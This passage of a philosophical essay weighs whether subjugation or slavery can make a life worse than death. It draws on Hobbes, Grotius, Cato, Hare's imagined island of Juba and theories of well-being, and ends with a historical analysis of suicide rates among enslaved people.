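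The Dutch jurist Grotius had made much the same argument a generation earlier. In *Precautions Against Rashly Engaging in War, Even Upon Just Grounds*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he discusses the states of Gaul, which debated whether to choose liberty or peace. He takes liberty to mean self-government, and peace to mean escaping extermination. He thinks reason favours peace, because life is "the foundation of every blessing". He compares the choice to the one sailors face in a storm, when they should throw the cargo overboard but not the crew.

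But life is also necessary for every evil, since only a living prisoner can suffer torture. Because every good requires life, death would deprive a slave of all the goods in his future, but it doesn't follow that those goods outweigh the evils.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving life so "as not to be weary of it". In a later book he says that life's pains can be so great that, unless people foresee a quick end to them, they count death among the goods. In *Hobbes and the Two Faces of Ethics*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh concludes that by "self-preservation" Hobbes meant preserving a life worth living, and that he thought ending one's life unreasonable as long as there is reasonable hope of escaping abject misery. Hobbes allowed that disgrace could cause such misery, writing that a son would rather die than live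 in infamy after executing his parent on the sovereign's orders.

Hobbes accepted that misery can make a life worse than death, but he did not think that having a master does. In his view every subject has a master, because a king whom the people choose has the same absolute power as a conqueror. He admitted that people can imagine many bad effects of such power, but he thought the alternative, a perpetual war of everyone against everyone, was much worse. A republican can reply that Hobbes was wrong to think government must be absolute.

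*Hobbes and the Rationality of Self-Preservation* (2013) points out that Hobbes acknowledged some people prefer their natural liberty to survival. This is a problem for him because he also says that people call "good" whatever they desire. Hobbes answers, as Gorham explains, that a good can be real or merely apparent, and that passion can lead people to overrate liberty. For this answer to apply to someone who would rather die than submit, Hobbes would have to show that the person has misjudged what life under a master would be like, or how much liberty is worth to them.

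Hobbes also claims that the defeated man's promise binds him, even though he made it out of fear. Once the victor trusts him to move about freely, he is a "servant" who must obey his master and cannot complain of injury even if his master kills him. Rousseau denied that a robber's victim has any duty to hand over his purse, and most readers will feel that the servant has no duty to obey either. Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, defends Hobbes's view that agreements made under threat of violence are binding.

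A captive can sensibly say whatever will save his life and still owe his captor nothing, so the case for staying alive does not depend on settling this dispute. Choosing to live does not commit him to obeying. Even Hobbes thought that captives in chains, whom he called slaves, owe their masters nothing and may justly kill them to escape. Luban (2018), in *Hobbesian Slavery*, notes that Hobbes gave this unlimited right of forcible resistance to slaves and to nobody else in a state.

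### Cato's advice to his son

In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, the North African bishop Augustine responds to people who cited Cato in defence of suicide. If living under Caesar was a disgrace, he asks, why did Cato urge his son to do so and to trust in Caesar's generosity?

Augustine compares Cato with Torquatus, a commander whom Romans praised for putting his own son to death because the son had fought the enemy against orders, even though he won. Augustine concludes that Cato cannot have thought it shameful to live under Caesar, since he would then have been no more willing than Torquatus to spare his son. He suspects that Cato begrudged Caesar the glory of pardoning him or, to put it more kindly, was ashamed to let Caesar have it.

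A defender of Cato can say that father and son were in different positions, because Cato had led the resistance for years and his son had much less to take back. This clears Cato of inconsistency, but the defender has to give up the general claim that death is better than submission.

Cato's advice is also some evidence of what he thought would be good for his son, a point Augustine does not make. Pride and reputation can matter as much as our own good when we choose for ourselves, but when we advise a child we love, we usually think mainly about how the child's life will go. Seneca asked his reader whether he would not rather see his own son die like the Spartan boy than grow old by yielding. Cato, whom Seneca admired, faced a similar choice about his own son and wanted him to live.

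Love may lead a parent to want a child to live even when the child's life will be terrible. Cato also expected Caesar to be merciful, so his advice isn't evidence about life under a cruel master. But it suggests that even he thought a life at Caesar's discretion could be worth having if Caesar mostly left his son alone.

### The argument from hope

A subjugated person may later become free. The man of Rhodes appealed to this possibility when he said from his cage that a living person may hope for anything. To state the argument exactly, let *p* be the probability that the person will become free. Let *F* be the value of the rest of their life if they do, including the years before their release, and let *S* be its value if the subjugation lasts until they die. With death at zero, living on is better than death if

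*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S* > 0

Suppose that *F* is 60 and *S* is −10. The sum is 70*p* − 10, which is positive whenever *p* is above one in seven. Someone with a one-in-five chance of release has prospects worth 4. This person still has reason to live, even though lasting subjugation would be worse than death for them and is four times as likely as freedom.

Grotius had already stated a similar rule in words. He says that when the good and evil in a choice are hard to compare, we may choose it if its tendency to good, relative to its tendency to evil, is greater than the evil relative to the good. If "tendency" means probability, as Abizadeh thinks, this rule gives the same answer. The evil of 10 is one-sixth of the good of 60, so the odds of release must be better than one to six, which is a probability above one in seven.

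The answer depends heavily on how bad lasting subjugation would be. If the master is a torturer and *S* is −200, the chance of release must be above about 77% for the person to be better off alive. If *S* is above zero, the person is better off alive even with no chance of release.

Small chances of release add up over time. A captive with a 1% chance of release each year has about a 15% chance of being freed within sixteen years. But a captive freed in old age has only a few years to enjoy freedom, so *F* is lower for someone who has to wait a long time.

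People in misery are likely to underestimate their chances. Hobbes thought that we count death as a good when we cannot see a quick end to our pain, and Abizadeh adds that such foresight tends to be short-sighted. Hobbes may have known this from experience. Gui Patin, a doctor who treated him in Paris, reported that he had been in so much pain that he wanted to end his life. Hobbes lived nearly thirty more years, to the age of 91. He was ill, not enslaved, but Douglass made a similar mistake when he despaired in jail only about a week before Auld sent him to Baltimore. Books by people who overestimated their chances are harder to find, because those who waited all their lives for a freedom that never came were seldom able to write one.

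Hope can also be a reason to fight. Grotius quotes Tacitus, who said that an oppressed people may win back its liberty by a bold attempt, and will be no more subject than before if it fails. The second claim is true only if the rebels survive and their masters do not punish them with something worse, as Douglass and his friends expected theirs to do if they failed. The calculation above compares living on with dying, but someone who has decided to live still has to compare revolting with waiting.

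Seneca knew the argument from hope and rejected it. He thought that even certain rewards could not justify the Rhodian's choice to stay alive. He also insisted that Socrates did not spend his thirty days in prison thinking that so long a wait left room for hope.

Seneca might mean that the disgrace of accepting the cage is itself a great evil for the prisoner. If that disgrace is worth −70, we must subtract 70 from both futures. *F* becomes −10 and *S* becomes −80, so no chance of release is high enough to make staying alive better for him than death. But this implies that a man who leaves the cage and lives happily for decades would still have been better off dead because he once agreed to stay in it. Few people would say this. Alternatively, Seneca might mean that honour matters more than the prisoner's own good, in which case he is not denying that the prisoner would be better off alive.

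Hope matters less as *p* falls. With *F* at 60 and *S* at −10, a 1% chance of release leaves prospects worth −9.3, and as *p* approaches zero they approach −10, the value of lasting subjugation. In principle, a tiny chance of release could still make life better than death if freedom were valuable enough, as a one in 600 chance would if *F* were 6,000. But an ordinary human life could be 600 times as good as lasting slavery is bad only if the slavery were barely worse than death. A tiny chance of rescue may also come with a tiny chance of something much worse.

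The argument from hope therefore does not apply to someone whose subjugation is certain to be permanent, as human subjugation to a superintelligence might be. Whether life is worse than death for that person depends entirely on whether *S* is above or below zero.

### Hare's imagined island

The English philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) described a form of slavery in which *S* would probably be above zero. Hare had done forced labour as a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War. As a utilitarian, he judged actions and institutions by how well they serve everyone's interests overall. Critics often object that utilitarians would have to approve of slavery if it made people better off on the whole, and Hare answered them in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979).

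In *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), Stephen Clark summarises an example of Hare's. On the imaginary island of Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica, a neighbouring island, are free but poor because their government is inefficient. They regularly try to become slaves in Juba.

If the Camaicans' lives are worth living and the slaves' lives are better, then the slaves' lives are worth living too. Both premises are needed, because one life can be better than another and still be worse than death. Hare made the islands up, so they are not evidence about how real slaves fared, but they make it hard to maintain that slavery must always be worse than death. Anyone who claims this must either hold that every free Camaican would be better off dead too, or explain why people who want to be slaves in Juba are so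 badly wrong about their own good.

The example is consistent with freedom mattering a great deal. Suppose freedom adds 30 units of well-being to a person's life, and Camaica's poverty takes away 50 compared with the comforts of Juba. A Camaican who became a slave in Juba would lose 30 and gain 50, leaving her better off by 20.

Hare nevertheless condemned slavery. He thought that, given human nature, masters were unlikely to treat their slaves humanely, and that owning people would gradually corrupt the masters until any advantages of the system disappeared. In his view, slavery is wrong because it increases misery in practice, not because it violates fundamental human rights. *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013), an online discussion started by a doctoral student in philosophy, quotes Hare's admission that his theory is "exposed to the facts". A utilitarian cannot work out from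 first principles that slavery is wrong, and has to show from history that it causes misery.

Hare's example leaves out much of what slavery has usually been. The participants in that discussion do not mention Juba, but one of them, Hedonic Treader, says the whole point of slavery is to use force instead of bargaining. Juba's planters would hardly need force, since they could hire the Camaicans who are so eager to work there. Another, DanielLC, is sceptical of laws to protect slaves, because there is no simple way to tell whether masters are abusing them. He would make the slaves employees and let them decide which conditions to accept.

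Locke made a similar distinction. In *Of Slavery*, he says that people in ancient Israel who sold themselves did so "only to drudgery, not to slavery", because the buyer could not kill or maim them as he pleased and had to release them at a set time. The people of Juba have no release date, but they are safe from the cruelty Locke had in mind. Patterson's definition of slavery includes violence, dishonour and the loss of recognised family ties. Hare's definition, as Clark reports it, includes none of these. For Hare, a slave is someone whose rights, if she has any, come only from laws she had no part in making, and who cannot appeal against her owner.

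We can therefore learn very little about Maryland or Jamaica from Juba. But Hare's slaves are still subjugated, since they cannot appeal against their owners and are well off only as long as the elite remains benevolent. With the violence removed, their situation is close to subjugation without suffering. Anyone who thinks that domination alone is worse than death has to say that the slaves in Juba would be better off dead, which seems very hard to believe unless being unfree is a far greater evil than the slaves themselves suppose.

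Mark Gubrud, another participant in the discussion, asks what we should say about slaves whose masters keep them happy with drugs, surgery or genetic engineering. If pleasure is all that matters for well-being, these slaves might have excellent lives. Many people will find this disturbing, just as they would refuse Nozick's experience machine. Gubrud's case is a reason not to rely only on how content the people of Juba are, but it does not show that their lives contain more bad than good.

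### Why this does not excuse slavery

Defenders of slavery have used the slave's preference for life to excuse the master. Hobbes said that the servant could not complain of injury because he owed his life to the agreement, and Locke denied that slavery injured a captive who had forfeited his life. In *Why was Slavery Wrong?*, David Ellerman says both philosophers treated the enslavement of war captives as an exchange based on the captive's ongoing consent.

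A captive who goes on living does not thereby consent to being a slave. Suppose again that freedom is worth 100 to him, slavery 20 and death 0. A master who enslaves him leaves him 20 better off than if he had killed him, but 80 worse off than if he had let him go. The master had no right to kill him, so he deserves no credit for sparing him. Similarly, a kidnapper who feeds his victim well and keeps her in good company has still wronged her by kidnapping her, even if she never wishes she were dead.

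Juba's elite could admit the Camaicans as free workers and give them the same food and safety, so the benefits of moving there do not justify owning them. If the elite will admit them only as slaves, it is taking advantage of their poverty.

Opponents of slavery therefore do not need to claim that slaves would be better off dead, and the claim can make some crimes against slaves look less serious. A trader who drowned his captives would have done them a terrible further wrong, partly because many of them still had lives worth living. If every slave's life were worse than death, drowning them would have spared them something worse.

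## Whether lost freedom alone can outweigh everything else in a life

The contented slaves on Hare's island of Juba would be better off dead only if being unfree were a very great evil in itself. To see how great, suppose a woman lives under a master's complete and permanent power but has comfort, good health, safety and close friends. Her future contains 40 units of these goods and no suffering, so it would be worth 40 if death were worth zero and freedom made no difference to her well-being.

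How much her lack of freedom lowers this figure depends on how freedom relates to the other goods in a life. The four models in the table are this report's own analysis, and the numbers are only illustrations.

| How freedom matters | What her future is worth | Compared with death |
|---|---|---|
| Domination is one evil among others | 40 − 30 = 10, or 40 − 50 = −10 | Better or worse, depending on the cost |
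| Freedom multiplies other goods | 0 × 40 = 0 | Equal |
| Freedom has absolute priority | Less than nothing, whatever the other goods | Worse |
| Only some goods depend on freedom | 40 − 25 = 15 | Better |

### How the models work

If domination is one evil among others, we subtract its harm just as we would subtract pain, and the woman's future is worse than death if that harm is above 40 units. More comfort or company can then make up for it. If the harm is 50, another 20 units of friendship would raise her future from −10 to 10. Anyone who thinks that no comforts could make up for slavery must reject this model.

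Freedom might instead work as a multiplier, so that other goods count fully for a free person, half as much for someone half free, and not at all for someone with no freedom. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds a similar view about autonomy. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, quotes his claim that a person's life goes better only if they are "leading it from the inside", according to their own beliefs about value. Mathison thinks this claim is too strong. An athlete who plays only for money still benefits from winning a championship, and a patient whose doctor treats her without her consent still benefits from recovering.

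Even if Kymlicka is right, the total loss of freedom only reduces the value of the woman's future to 0, which makes it equal to death. Suppose she then gets a toothache worth −1. If freedom multiplies only goods, her future is now worth −1, so a toothache has made her life worse than death. If freedom multiplies evils too, neither the toothache nor even torture would count, so no slave's life could be worse than death. Both results are hard to accept. A negative multiplier would put her future below 0 without the toothache, since −0.25 × 40 is −10, but then every new friend would make her life worse.

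Giving freedom absolute priority means comparing futures by their freedom alone and using other goods only to break a tie. This may be what people mean when they say that no comfort could make up for slavery. But if freedom is simply a good, the woman and a dead person both score zero for it, and her 40 units break the tie in favour of living. Priority makes her life worse than death only if domination is bad in itself, not just a lack of freedom, because she would then avoid something bad by dying.

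If freedom were worth more than anything else, even slight domination would outweigh any amount of health and friendship. A happy worker whose employer could fire her for talking about politics would be better off dead. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, sets aside the idea that freedom has this priority, and cites Kymlicka's remark that a valuable life is usually full of commitments and relationships. We seek these out even though they can reduce our freedom. A republican could reply that a commitment to a friend does not give the friend a master's power. But people also accept some domination in exchange for other things, such as a job with an employer who can fire them at will.

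More plausibly, some goods depend on freedom and others do not. Boccacci argues that even if a kind master leaves his slave plenty of choices, he makes them less valuable to her. They can't give her the standing of a free citizen, they do less for her self-respect, and she can't rely on having them tomorrow. In one of his examples, a slave's best option is lunch now and coffee later, which is worth 20 to her. Coffee first and lunch later is worth only 17, but she may choose it because her master could call her away before she gets the second thing. On Boccacci's figures, coffee first is the better choice if her master is more than 60% likely to call her away.

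The slave in this example is worse off because she doesn't know where she stands, but she has still had her coffee. If the woman with a master loses 25 of her 40 units in this way, she has 15 left. Even if every good in her life depended on freedom, losing them all would only bring her to zero.

### Why losing a good is not enough

Cicero's claim that a slave has "literally no life at all" implies at most that slavery is as bad as death. A slave's life can be worse than death only if it contains something bad in its own right, which Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, calls a "robust" bad. Pain is a robust bad, whereas a lack of pleasure is bad only by comparison with having pleasure.

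Shelly Kagan argued in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that a theory of what is good for people does not automatically tell us what is bad for them. Knowledge, for example, may be good for us without ignorance being bad for us. If ignorance were bad for us, everyone's life would be infinitely bad, because, as Heathwood points out, there are infinitely many truths that even the most learned person will never know. Likewise, even if freedom is good for us, we cannot assume that lacking it is bad for us.

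Cicero may have meant instead that a slave's life is not the slave's own. Some philosophers make a similar claim about people without autonomy. Mathison objects that if this were true, we could not say how well such a person's life was going, or that it was worse than death, just as we cannot judge a man's finances from a stranger's bank account.

Mathison considers whether a lack of autonomy is a robust bad, meaning something bad in itself rather than just the absence of a good. Going from complete autonomy to none might take a person from 100 to 0, from 0 to −100, or from 50 to −50, and he favours the first. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman lives happily in a town that is secretly a television set, where the producers manipulate him and keep him from leaving. Mathison thinks Truman's life is still worth living, and so are the lives of the Epsilons, the contented lowest caste in *Brave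 New World*. He thinks slavery is so bad for people mostly because of other evils, including suffering.

Mathison admits that these cases do not settle which scale is right, because lacking autonomy might be bad for Truman but outweighed by his happiness. Imagining a life without the happiness does not help, since Mathison has no clear sense of how good or bad a life would be if it contained only some degree of autonomy. He also has no answer for someone who thinks lacking autonomy is mildly bad.

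But a mild evil would not make the woman's life worse than death, because it would have to outweigh all her health, comfort and friendships. Truman's case is useful evidence because, if lacking autonomy were that bad, it should have outweighed his happiness too. He does leave when he learns the truth, but he could want a better life without wishing he had never lived.

Cases like Truman's may disturb us partly because the producers are wronging him. Mathison thinks we easily mistake a wrong for a harm. An addict and a victim of indoctrination may lose the same amount of autonomy, and he believes the loss is equally bad for both, although only the indoctrinated person was wronged.

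Domination is a better candidate for a robust bad than a lack of autonomy is. A castaway on a small island has few options but nobody to obey. The woman has a master, and her relationship with him is part of her life as well as a sign of what it lacks. She may also have a good deal of autonomy if he lets her live by her own beliefs. Mathison's argument therefore doesn't settle whether having a master is bad in itself.

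### What the evil could be

For a hedonist, the evil could only be an unpleasant experience. The woman might feel humiliated whenever she remembers that she has a master. Heathwood notes that hedonists should count unpleasant feelings that aren't painful, such as nausea or an itch one can't scratch, and humiliation is presumably one of them. If she felt it constantly, it could outweigh her comforts. But she would then be suffering, so this would not be a case of lost freedom alone. If she never learned that she had a master, a hedonist would find no harm in it unless the master acted.

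Some objective list theorists would say that not knowing is itself bad for her. Thomas Hurka, whose work Mathison discusses, argues that false beliefs about our own place in the world are an evil, and a greater one than true beliefs about it are a good. This would count against the woman's life if she wrongly believed that the law protected her, but not if she knew exactly what her master could do and did not mind.

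A desire theorist would ask what she wants. Kagan doubts that an unfulfilled desire is a robust bad, since someone who doesn't get what they want has only missed a benefit. Heathwood replies that a day without sun is neither good nor bad for someone who doesn't care about the weather, but seems worse than neutral, and so bad, for someone who wants sunshine.

Heathwood tentatively concludes that getting what we are averse to is bad for us, but failing to get what we want is not. On this view, it matters whether the woman would merely like to be free or hates having a master. If she hates it more than she wants all the good things she has, her life could be worse than death.

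Lost freedom could make a life worse than death without causing any suffering, if the person did not know that she had a master. Suppose that Truman hates nothing so much as the idea of someone controlling him, but enjoys every day of his life in the town and never learns that he is controlled. On a simple desire theory, his life might be worse than death. A committed desire theorist can accept this. But it seems more plausible that he would be better off free than that he would be better off dead, which is a reason to doubt that going against a person's aversion can harm them so much if they never find out.

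An objective list theorist can treat subordination as an evil whatever the woman feels or wants. A writer for Technology and Society uses Aristotle to argue that slavery is bad for the enslaved person even if he chose to live under another's control. Aristotle himself thought that some people were slaves by nature and benefited from having a master, so the argument applies only to people he considered fully capable of running their own lives.

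Kolodny argues that we have a claim against being ranked below others, and being ranked this way might also be what makes subjugation bad for the person who lives it. But having a claim against something does not make it bad for us. A landowner has a claim against trespassers on a field she never visits, though they may not harm her by crossing it. On Kolodny's account, the people involved must also be aware of the subordination. Pettit observes that a weaker person can presumably end it by refusing to submit. Douglass knew that his master Freeland was in no way his superior, so he may have escaped some of this evil while he was still a slave.

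An objective list theorist must still explain how bad subordination is. Adding it to the list of evils does not show that it lowers the woman's well-being by 50 units rather than 5.

### Williams on reasons to go on living

The English philosopher Bernard Williams helps explain why subjugation might be unbearable for one person and tolerable for another. He observed that we have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. I want to eat when I am hungry, but this gives me no reason to stay alive so that I can be hungry again. Someone who seriously considers whether to go on living, and decides to do so, must have another kind of desire, such as wanting to see her daughter grow up. Williams called such desires "categorical" because they settle whether the person wants a future.

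Categorical desires can be ordinary. Williams (1981) wrote in *Persons, Character and Morality* that the concerns that carry us forward "may be of a relatively everyday kind", and that one good sign that a life has a point is that the question of whether it has one never comes up.

Subjugation threatens some of these desires much more than others. Cato had spent his career defending a republic in which no citizen had a master, and Caesar's victory ended it. Cato may have had no other desire strong enough to make him want to go on living. A merchant in Utica who wanted to see his sons married could still want this under Caesar. Suppose both men would have the same comforts and friendships, worth 40 units to each. If having a master takes away 50 units for Cato, because he hates it so much, and only 5 for the merchant, their futures are worth −10 and 35. Both men could then be right about their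 own lives if Cato judged his future worse than death and the merchant wanted to live.

This is the most plausible way for lost freedom to outweigh everything else. But someone who hates his condition that much will usually suffer from it, as Cato surely would have, so a clear case without suffering is hard to find.

Losing every categorical desire also does not by itself make a life worse than death. A person with no such desires lacks the reason to go on living that they would give her, but she does not therefore have a reason to die, and she may still enjoy her days. A categorical desire can also be for someone else's good, so a slave mother might have the strongest possible reason to stay alive for her child even if her own future held more bad than good.

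People can also find new reasons to live. Douglass hated being a slave, but he found a purpose in teaching his Sunday school. Someone certain that he would never be free could have cared about those pupils just as much. Cato killed himself before he could find out whether anything could replace the republic for him.

### Serfs, wives and the subjects of dictators

The strong view is that subjugation alone makes any life worse than death, however much comfort and friendship it contains. On this view, an enormous number of real people have had lives worse than death. Law and custom tied medieval serfs to a lord's land. Under coverture, the English common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's, a married woman generally could not make contracts or control her own earnings. Many millions have lived under kings and dictators they could not remove.

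Most of these people also endured illness, hunger or grief, which the woman with 40 units does not. If subjugation alone makes her life worse than death, it is hard to see how theirs could have been worth living. Yet serfs fell in love, brought up children and mourned the dead for what they had lost by dying.

Mathison makes a similar objection to Kymlicka. Interfering with people for their own good is so common that, if autonomy were a condition of all other value, a great many lives would have no value. Kolodny pressed a related worry against Pettit, that a condition nobody can escape is hardly worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this worry "cheap domination". The strong view faces a greater difficulty, because it would make an ordinary condition worse than death.

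A defender of the strong view could accept that most people in history would have been better off dead. Any reluctance we feel to believe this about our ancestors does not prove it false. But the strong view itself rests largely on how we react to the thought of being a slave. If our reactions to the lives of serfs are not evidence, the defender needs to explain why our reactions to slavery should carry so much weight.

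A more promising claim is that most of these people lived under less than a slave owner's power. Since domination comes in degrees, suppose that complete domination takes 50 units from a life and that lesser domination takes proportionately less. A wife whose husband had 60% of a slave owner's power over her would lose 30 of her 40 units, leaving 10. Her life would be worse than death only if he had more than 80% of that power.

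This would exclude many serfs and wives, but not everyone whose life seems worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans hold that only outside checks can reduce domination, not self-restraint by the powerful. The subjects of a gentle but absolute monarch are therefore as dominated as those of a cruel one with the same powers. If complete domination makes a life worse than death, the peaceful lives of the gentle monarch's subjects are worse than death too.

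Much domination is also temporary. A wife regained her separate legal identity when her husband died, a serf might run away to a town, and a dictator might fall from power. Pettit reports that Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less bad, or not bad at all, if it is occasional, limited to certain parts of life or easy to escape. A defender of the strong view could therefore say that only permanent subjugation is worse than death.

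But permanence cannot by itself turn a good year into a bad one. Suppose the woman's 40 units are spread evenly over forty years. If domination takes away 0.75 units a year, each year is still worth 0.25 to her, and forty such years are better than ten followed by death. If it takes away 1.25 a year, each year is worth −0.25. Ten such years followed by thirty free ones, each worth 1, would total 27.5, while forty years under a master would total −10. Here permanence deprives her of the free years that would have made her future worth having. Knowing that her subjugation will never end might make a good year bad, and this may be why Douglass spoke of "hopeless" bondage. But if the knowledge makes her despair, she is suffering as well as unfree.

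The remaining reply is that these people were partly independent. Serfs had families and their own plots to work, wives had friendships and religious lives, and no dictator can watch every household. Republicans will object that a wife is not free to choose her friends just because her husband allows it, which is fair if he could have stopped her. But often a husband or ruler could not have interfered, because he would not have known or could not have spared the effort. In those parts of their lives, people had some independence, which may have been enough to make their futures worth having.

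After these replies, the strong view no longer implies that most lives in history were worse than death, but it covers only domination that is nearly complete, permanent and present in every part of life. Hardly anyone has lived like that, and Brown's work suggests that even slave owners never achieved such control. The view therefore gets little support from the testimony of Douglass and Jacobs, who had friends, family and some chance of escape, and who also suffered a great deal.

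### What would settle the dispute

Some people who disagree about the woman with 40 units may be disagreeing about whether domination is a robust bad at all. We can test this by starting with a neutral life and adding only a master, much as Heathwood starts with indifference to the weather and adds a desire for sun. Imagine someone who sleeps without dreaming for ten years, during which nothing good or bad happens to her. Now suppose someone owns her throughout and could do whatever he liked to her, but does nothing. If having a master were a great evil in itself, the ten years should be terrible for her. Most people will probably think the master makes those years no worse, or only slightly worse.

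The test is not decisive, because republicans define domination as power over choices that a person is in a position to make, and a sleeping person makes none. But if having a master is bad only for people who have choices to make, perhaps it is bad because of its effect on those choices and on the lives they form. That would favour the model in which only some goods depend on freedom.

Others may agree that domination is a robust bad but disagree about its size. They could ask how much the woman should give up to be rid of a power that her master will never use. If her comforts and friendships add 40 units to her life and domination takes away 50, she would be better off giving them all up for an empty life without a master, since 0 is better than −10. If that seems a bad trade, domination must take away less than 40. People have given up a great deal for freedom, as Jacobs did in her attic,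 but she was escaping a power that Flint used.

Theories of well-being differ on whether the woman's own attitude should decide the matter, and no observation can settle that dispute. But observation could show how many people are like Cato and how many are like the merchant. The most useful witnesses would be people who have lived safely and comfortably under someone else's power, have also lived in freedom, and understood their position in both.

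## What people living without freedom have chosen and reported

We have hardly any testimony from people who lived comfortably both under a master and in freedom, but there is more evidence about people who both lost their freedom and suffered. Historians have tried to work out how often enslaved people ended their lives, and some prisoners have said they would rather die than stay in prison for good. Doctors have asked patients whether certain conditions would be worse than death, and asked people living in such conditions whether they are happy.

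### Suicide among the enslaved

Before the American Civil War, both opponents and defenders of slavery treated suicide among slaves as a measure of how bad slavery was. William Wells Brown, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, told a London audience in 1850 that slaves saw no value in life without liberty, and that the suicides among them continually proved it. George Fitzhugh, who defended slavery, claimed that all slaves were happy and so none killed themselves. Sommerville (2018) quotes both men in *Aberration of Mind* and concludes that nobody can calculate how common suicide among slaves was.

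The surviving records mention suicide most often on slave ships and soon after the captives landed. *The Power to Die* (Snyder, 2015), a history of slavery and suicide in British North America, draws on ships' logs, surgeons' journals, court records and the narratives of former slaves. A review of the book in *Choice* magazine refers to an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of captives killed themselves during the Middle Passage, the crossing from Africa to the Americas. Sommerville cites an account of voyages between 1792 and 1796 that puts the share at just over 7 percent.

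These percentages seem too high if they refer to everyone on board. Over the whole history of the Atlantic trade, about one captive in seven died at sea, mostly of disease, so a suicide rate of 7 percent would account for about half of all the deaths. The figure is easier to believe as a share of deaths, which would mean that about 1 percent of captives killed themselves. Even that rate, over a voyage of about two months, is equivalent to about 6,000 suicides a year for every 100,000 people, compared with about 14 in the United States today.

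On land, suicide seems to have been more common in the Caribbean than on the North American mainland. In The Junto's interview *Terri Snyder, The Power to Die* (2015), Snyder suggests this may be partly because so many Africans in the sugar colonies died within a year of arriving. She also warns that British parliamentary investigators asked witnesses directly about suicide in the West Indies, but nobody held a similar inquiry on the mainland. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the evidence was collected.

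The highest count comes from Cuba, where a commission met to investigate reports that 1,337 slaves had killed themselves between 1839 and 1845. Cuba had about 436,000 slaves at the time, so the reported deaths amount to about 44 a year per 100,000 slaves. By contrast, United States census marshals in South Carolina recorded four suicides in the year to May 1850, three of white people and one of an African American, according to CSI Dixie's *The Mortality Census*. The recorded rates were about 1 per 100,000 for white people and 0.3 for African Americans, most of whom were slaves.

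Taken at face value, the Cuban rate was well over a hundred times the rate among African Americans in South Carolina. Cuba's sugar plantations were deadly and many of its slaves had only recently arrived from Africa, but these conditions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The South Carolina rate for white people is also far too low to be credible, which suggests the marshals missed most suicides of every kind.

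### Why the counts are so low

James DeBow, who prepared the 1850 census for publication, guessed that at least a quarter of all deaths had gone unreported. Correcting for this would raise both South Carolina rates by only about a third. The classification of reported deaths is a bigger problem. The marshals listed 79 African American deaths as unspecified accidents and 852 as having an unknown cause. If three of these 931 people had killed themselves, the African American rate would have equalled the recorded white rate. Some white suicides must be in these categories too, so nobody can tell which group's true rate was higher.

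The marshals usually had to rely on what a slave's owner told them, and owners had reasons to hide a suicide. Charles Ball, a former slave, wrote that some disgrace fell on a master whose slave had killed himself, because neighbours suspected cruelty. Sommerville adds that owners may have feared imitation. Many owners also believed their own denials. One South Carolina planter refused to accept that a missing woman had killed herself, despite strong evidence, because he thought Black people lacked the courage. Newspapers also paid little attention to suicidal behaviour among African Americans. Of 96 stories about suicidal behaviour that a Richmond paper printed between November 1860 and December 1865, five concerned African Americans.

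Defenders of slavery used figures on insanity in the same way. *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* cited rates from the 1840 census of one insane person in 1,557 among Black people in the slave states and one in 163 in the free states, and concluded that slaves escaped the anxieties of freedom. The writer relied on the census despite knowing that critics had found gross errors in it.

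Owners had the opposite incentive when a suicide could bring them money. In eighteenth-century Virginia, an owner could ask the legislature to compensate him for the death of an "outlawed" slave, usually a runaway accused of a serious crime. Sommerville found 26 such petitions that gave suicide as the cause of death. She concludes from many kinds of sources that people most often explained a slave's suicide as a way to avoid punishment. She may well be right, but the petitions would give that impression anyway because they concerned fugitives who faced execution. Owners could not claim compensation for a slave who killed himself after years of quiet despair.

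It is also unclear which deaths to count as suicides. In September 1860, as tracking dogs closed in, an enslaved girl called Lovina fled into danger she knew she could not survive. The coroner's jury decided she had killed herself. CSI Dixie's *Suicide* asks whether she was choosing to die or to stop being a slave. Captives who stopped eating on the ships are also hard to classify, since some may have been too ill or too wretched to eat.

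A thesis from Montana State University, *African American suffering and suicide under slavery*, accepts that suicide rates among slaves in the South were surprisingly low. It attributes them to an African culture in which suicide is rare, citing low rates in Africa and among people of African descent elsewhere. But modern records may also undercount suicides among Black Americans. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* notes that known risk factors predict far more of these suicides than official figures show, and suggests that officials may be misclassifying some of them. The psychologist David Lester, who estimated a suicide rate for slaves, also suspected a cultural cause, but acknowledged that unambiguous data were hard to find.

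Suicide among slaves was therefore probably much more common than the census suggests, and it was very common on the ships. Yet even at the Cuban rate, fewer than one in a thousand slaves killed themselves in any one year.

### What the deaths can tell us

Many historians have described suicides by enslaved people as acts of resistance, since they deprived owners of labour and wealth. Sommerville objects that this confuses the effect of a death on the owner with the aim of the person who died. In the cases she collected, people were trying to escape beatings, rape, the sale of their families or execution. If she is right, most of them were fleeing suffering they expected soon, and their deaths are weak evidence about whether having a master would have been unbearable without that suffering.

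Some enslaved people who tried to kill themselves were mistaken about what lay ahead. In 1737 about a hundred Africans who had just landed on St Christopher tried to kill themselves together because a local slave had told them, as a cruel joke, that white men would put out their eyes and eat them. The slavery they faced was terrible, but it was not the future they were trying to avoid. Others believed death would return them to Africa and their families, so they were comparing slavery with going home.

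Sommerville thinks suicide may have become less common among slaves born in America, as they formed families and communities that helped them endure. Owners had as much legal power over these later generations as over the first, so if suicide did become rarer, something besides domination, such as terror, isolation and grief, must have driven many of the earlier deaths. But people born into slavery had never been free, and may also have felt the loss of freedom less sharply.

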